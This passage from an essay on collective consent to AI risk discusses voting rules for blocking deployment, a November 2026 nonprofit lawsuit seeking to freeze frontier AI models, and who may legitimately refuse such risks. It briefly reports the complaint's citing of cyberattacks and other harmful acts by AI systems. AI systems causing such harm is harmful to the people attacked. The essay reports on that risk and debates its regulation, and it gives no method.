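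Suppose the million residents can deploy the system now, test it for another year or never deploy it. A group can block an option if its share of the population plus the share of options it prefers to that one exceeds 100 percent. Residents who rank immediate deployment last prefer two of the three options to it, so they can block it if they make up just over a third of the population. The 2,000 patients make up only 0.2 percent, so they couldn't block a decision never to deploy, although it would mean certain death for them. The size of a blocking group also depends on how officials divide the options. If they listed nine lengths of delay in place of the two alternatives to immediate deployment, just over a tenth of the residents could block it. A formal rule can protect people who refuse a risk, but someone must first decide what to put on the ballot, and children and future generations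 still have no vote.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful acts by AI systems, as well as the companies' own statements that their technology might one day destroy humanity.

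The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Swenson notes that some AI company leaders have supported slowing development so safety measures can catch up.

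Public warnings by executives make it hard for a company to claim it never noticed the danger, so any dispute about recklessness would depend on whether the risk was justified. The complaint also attacks the idea that this development is "inevitable". If a rival would build the same system anyway, a company that stopped alone might not lower the expected number of deaths. A consequentialist who ranks outcomes by total deaths would then see little reason for the company to stop, while one who considers deaths she causes herself to be worse could still refuse to take part. A court order against all five companies would partly remove the excuse that a rival would build the system anyway, though it wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

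The four groups don't represent everyone AI endangers, and nobody elected them to refuse a risk on the public's behalf. A judge who ruled in their favour would protect people who never agreed to the danger, but might also keep a treatment from patients who would gladly accept it. Legislators have a better claim to decide for a whole country. Swenson reports that Congress had not regulated AI and that President Trump had so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, although the Democrats who won back Congress that month were calling for regulation. Even a clear vote in Congress would give only one country's consent to a risk that people everywhere would bear.
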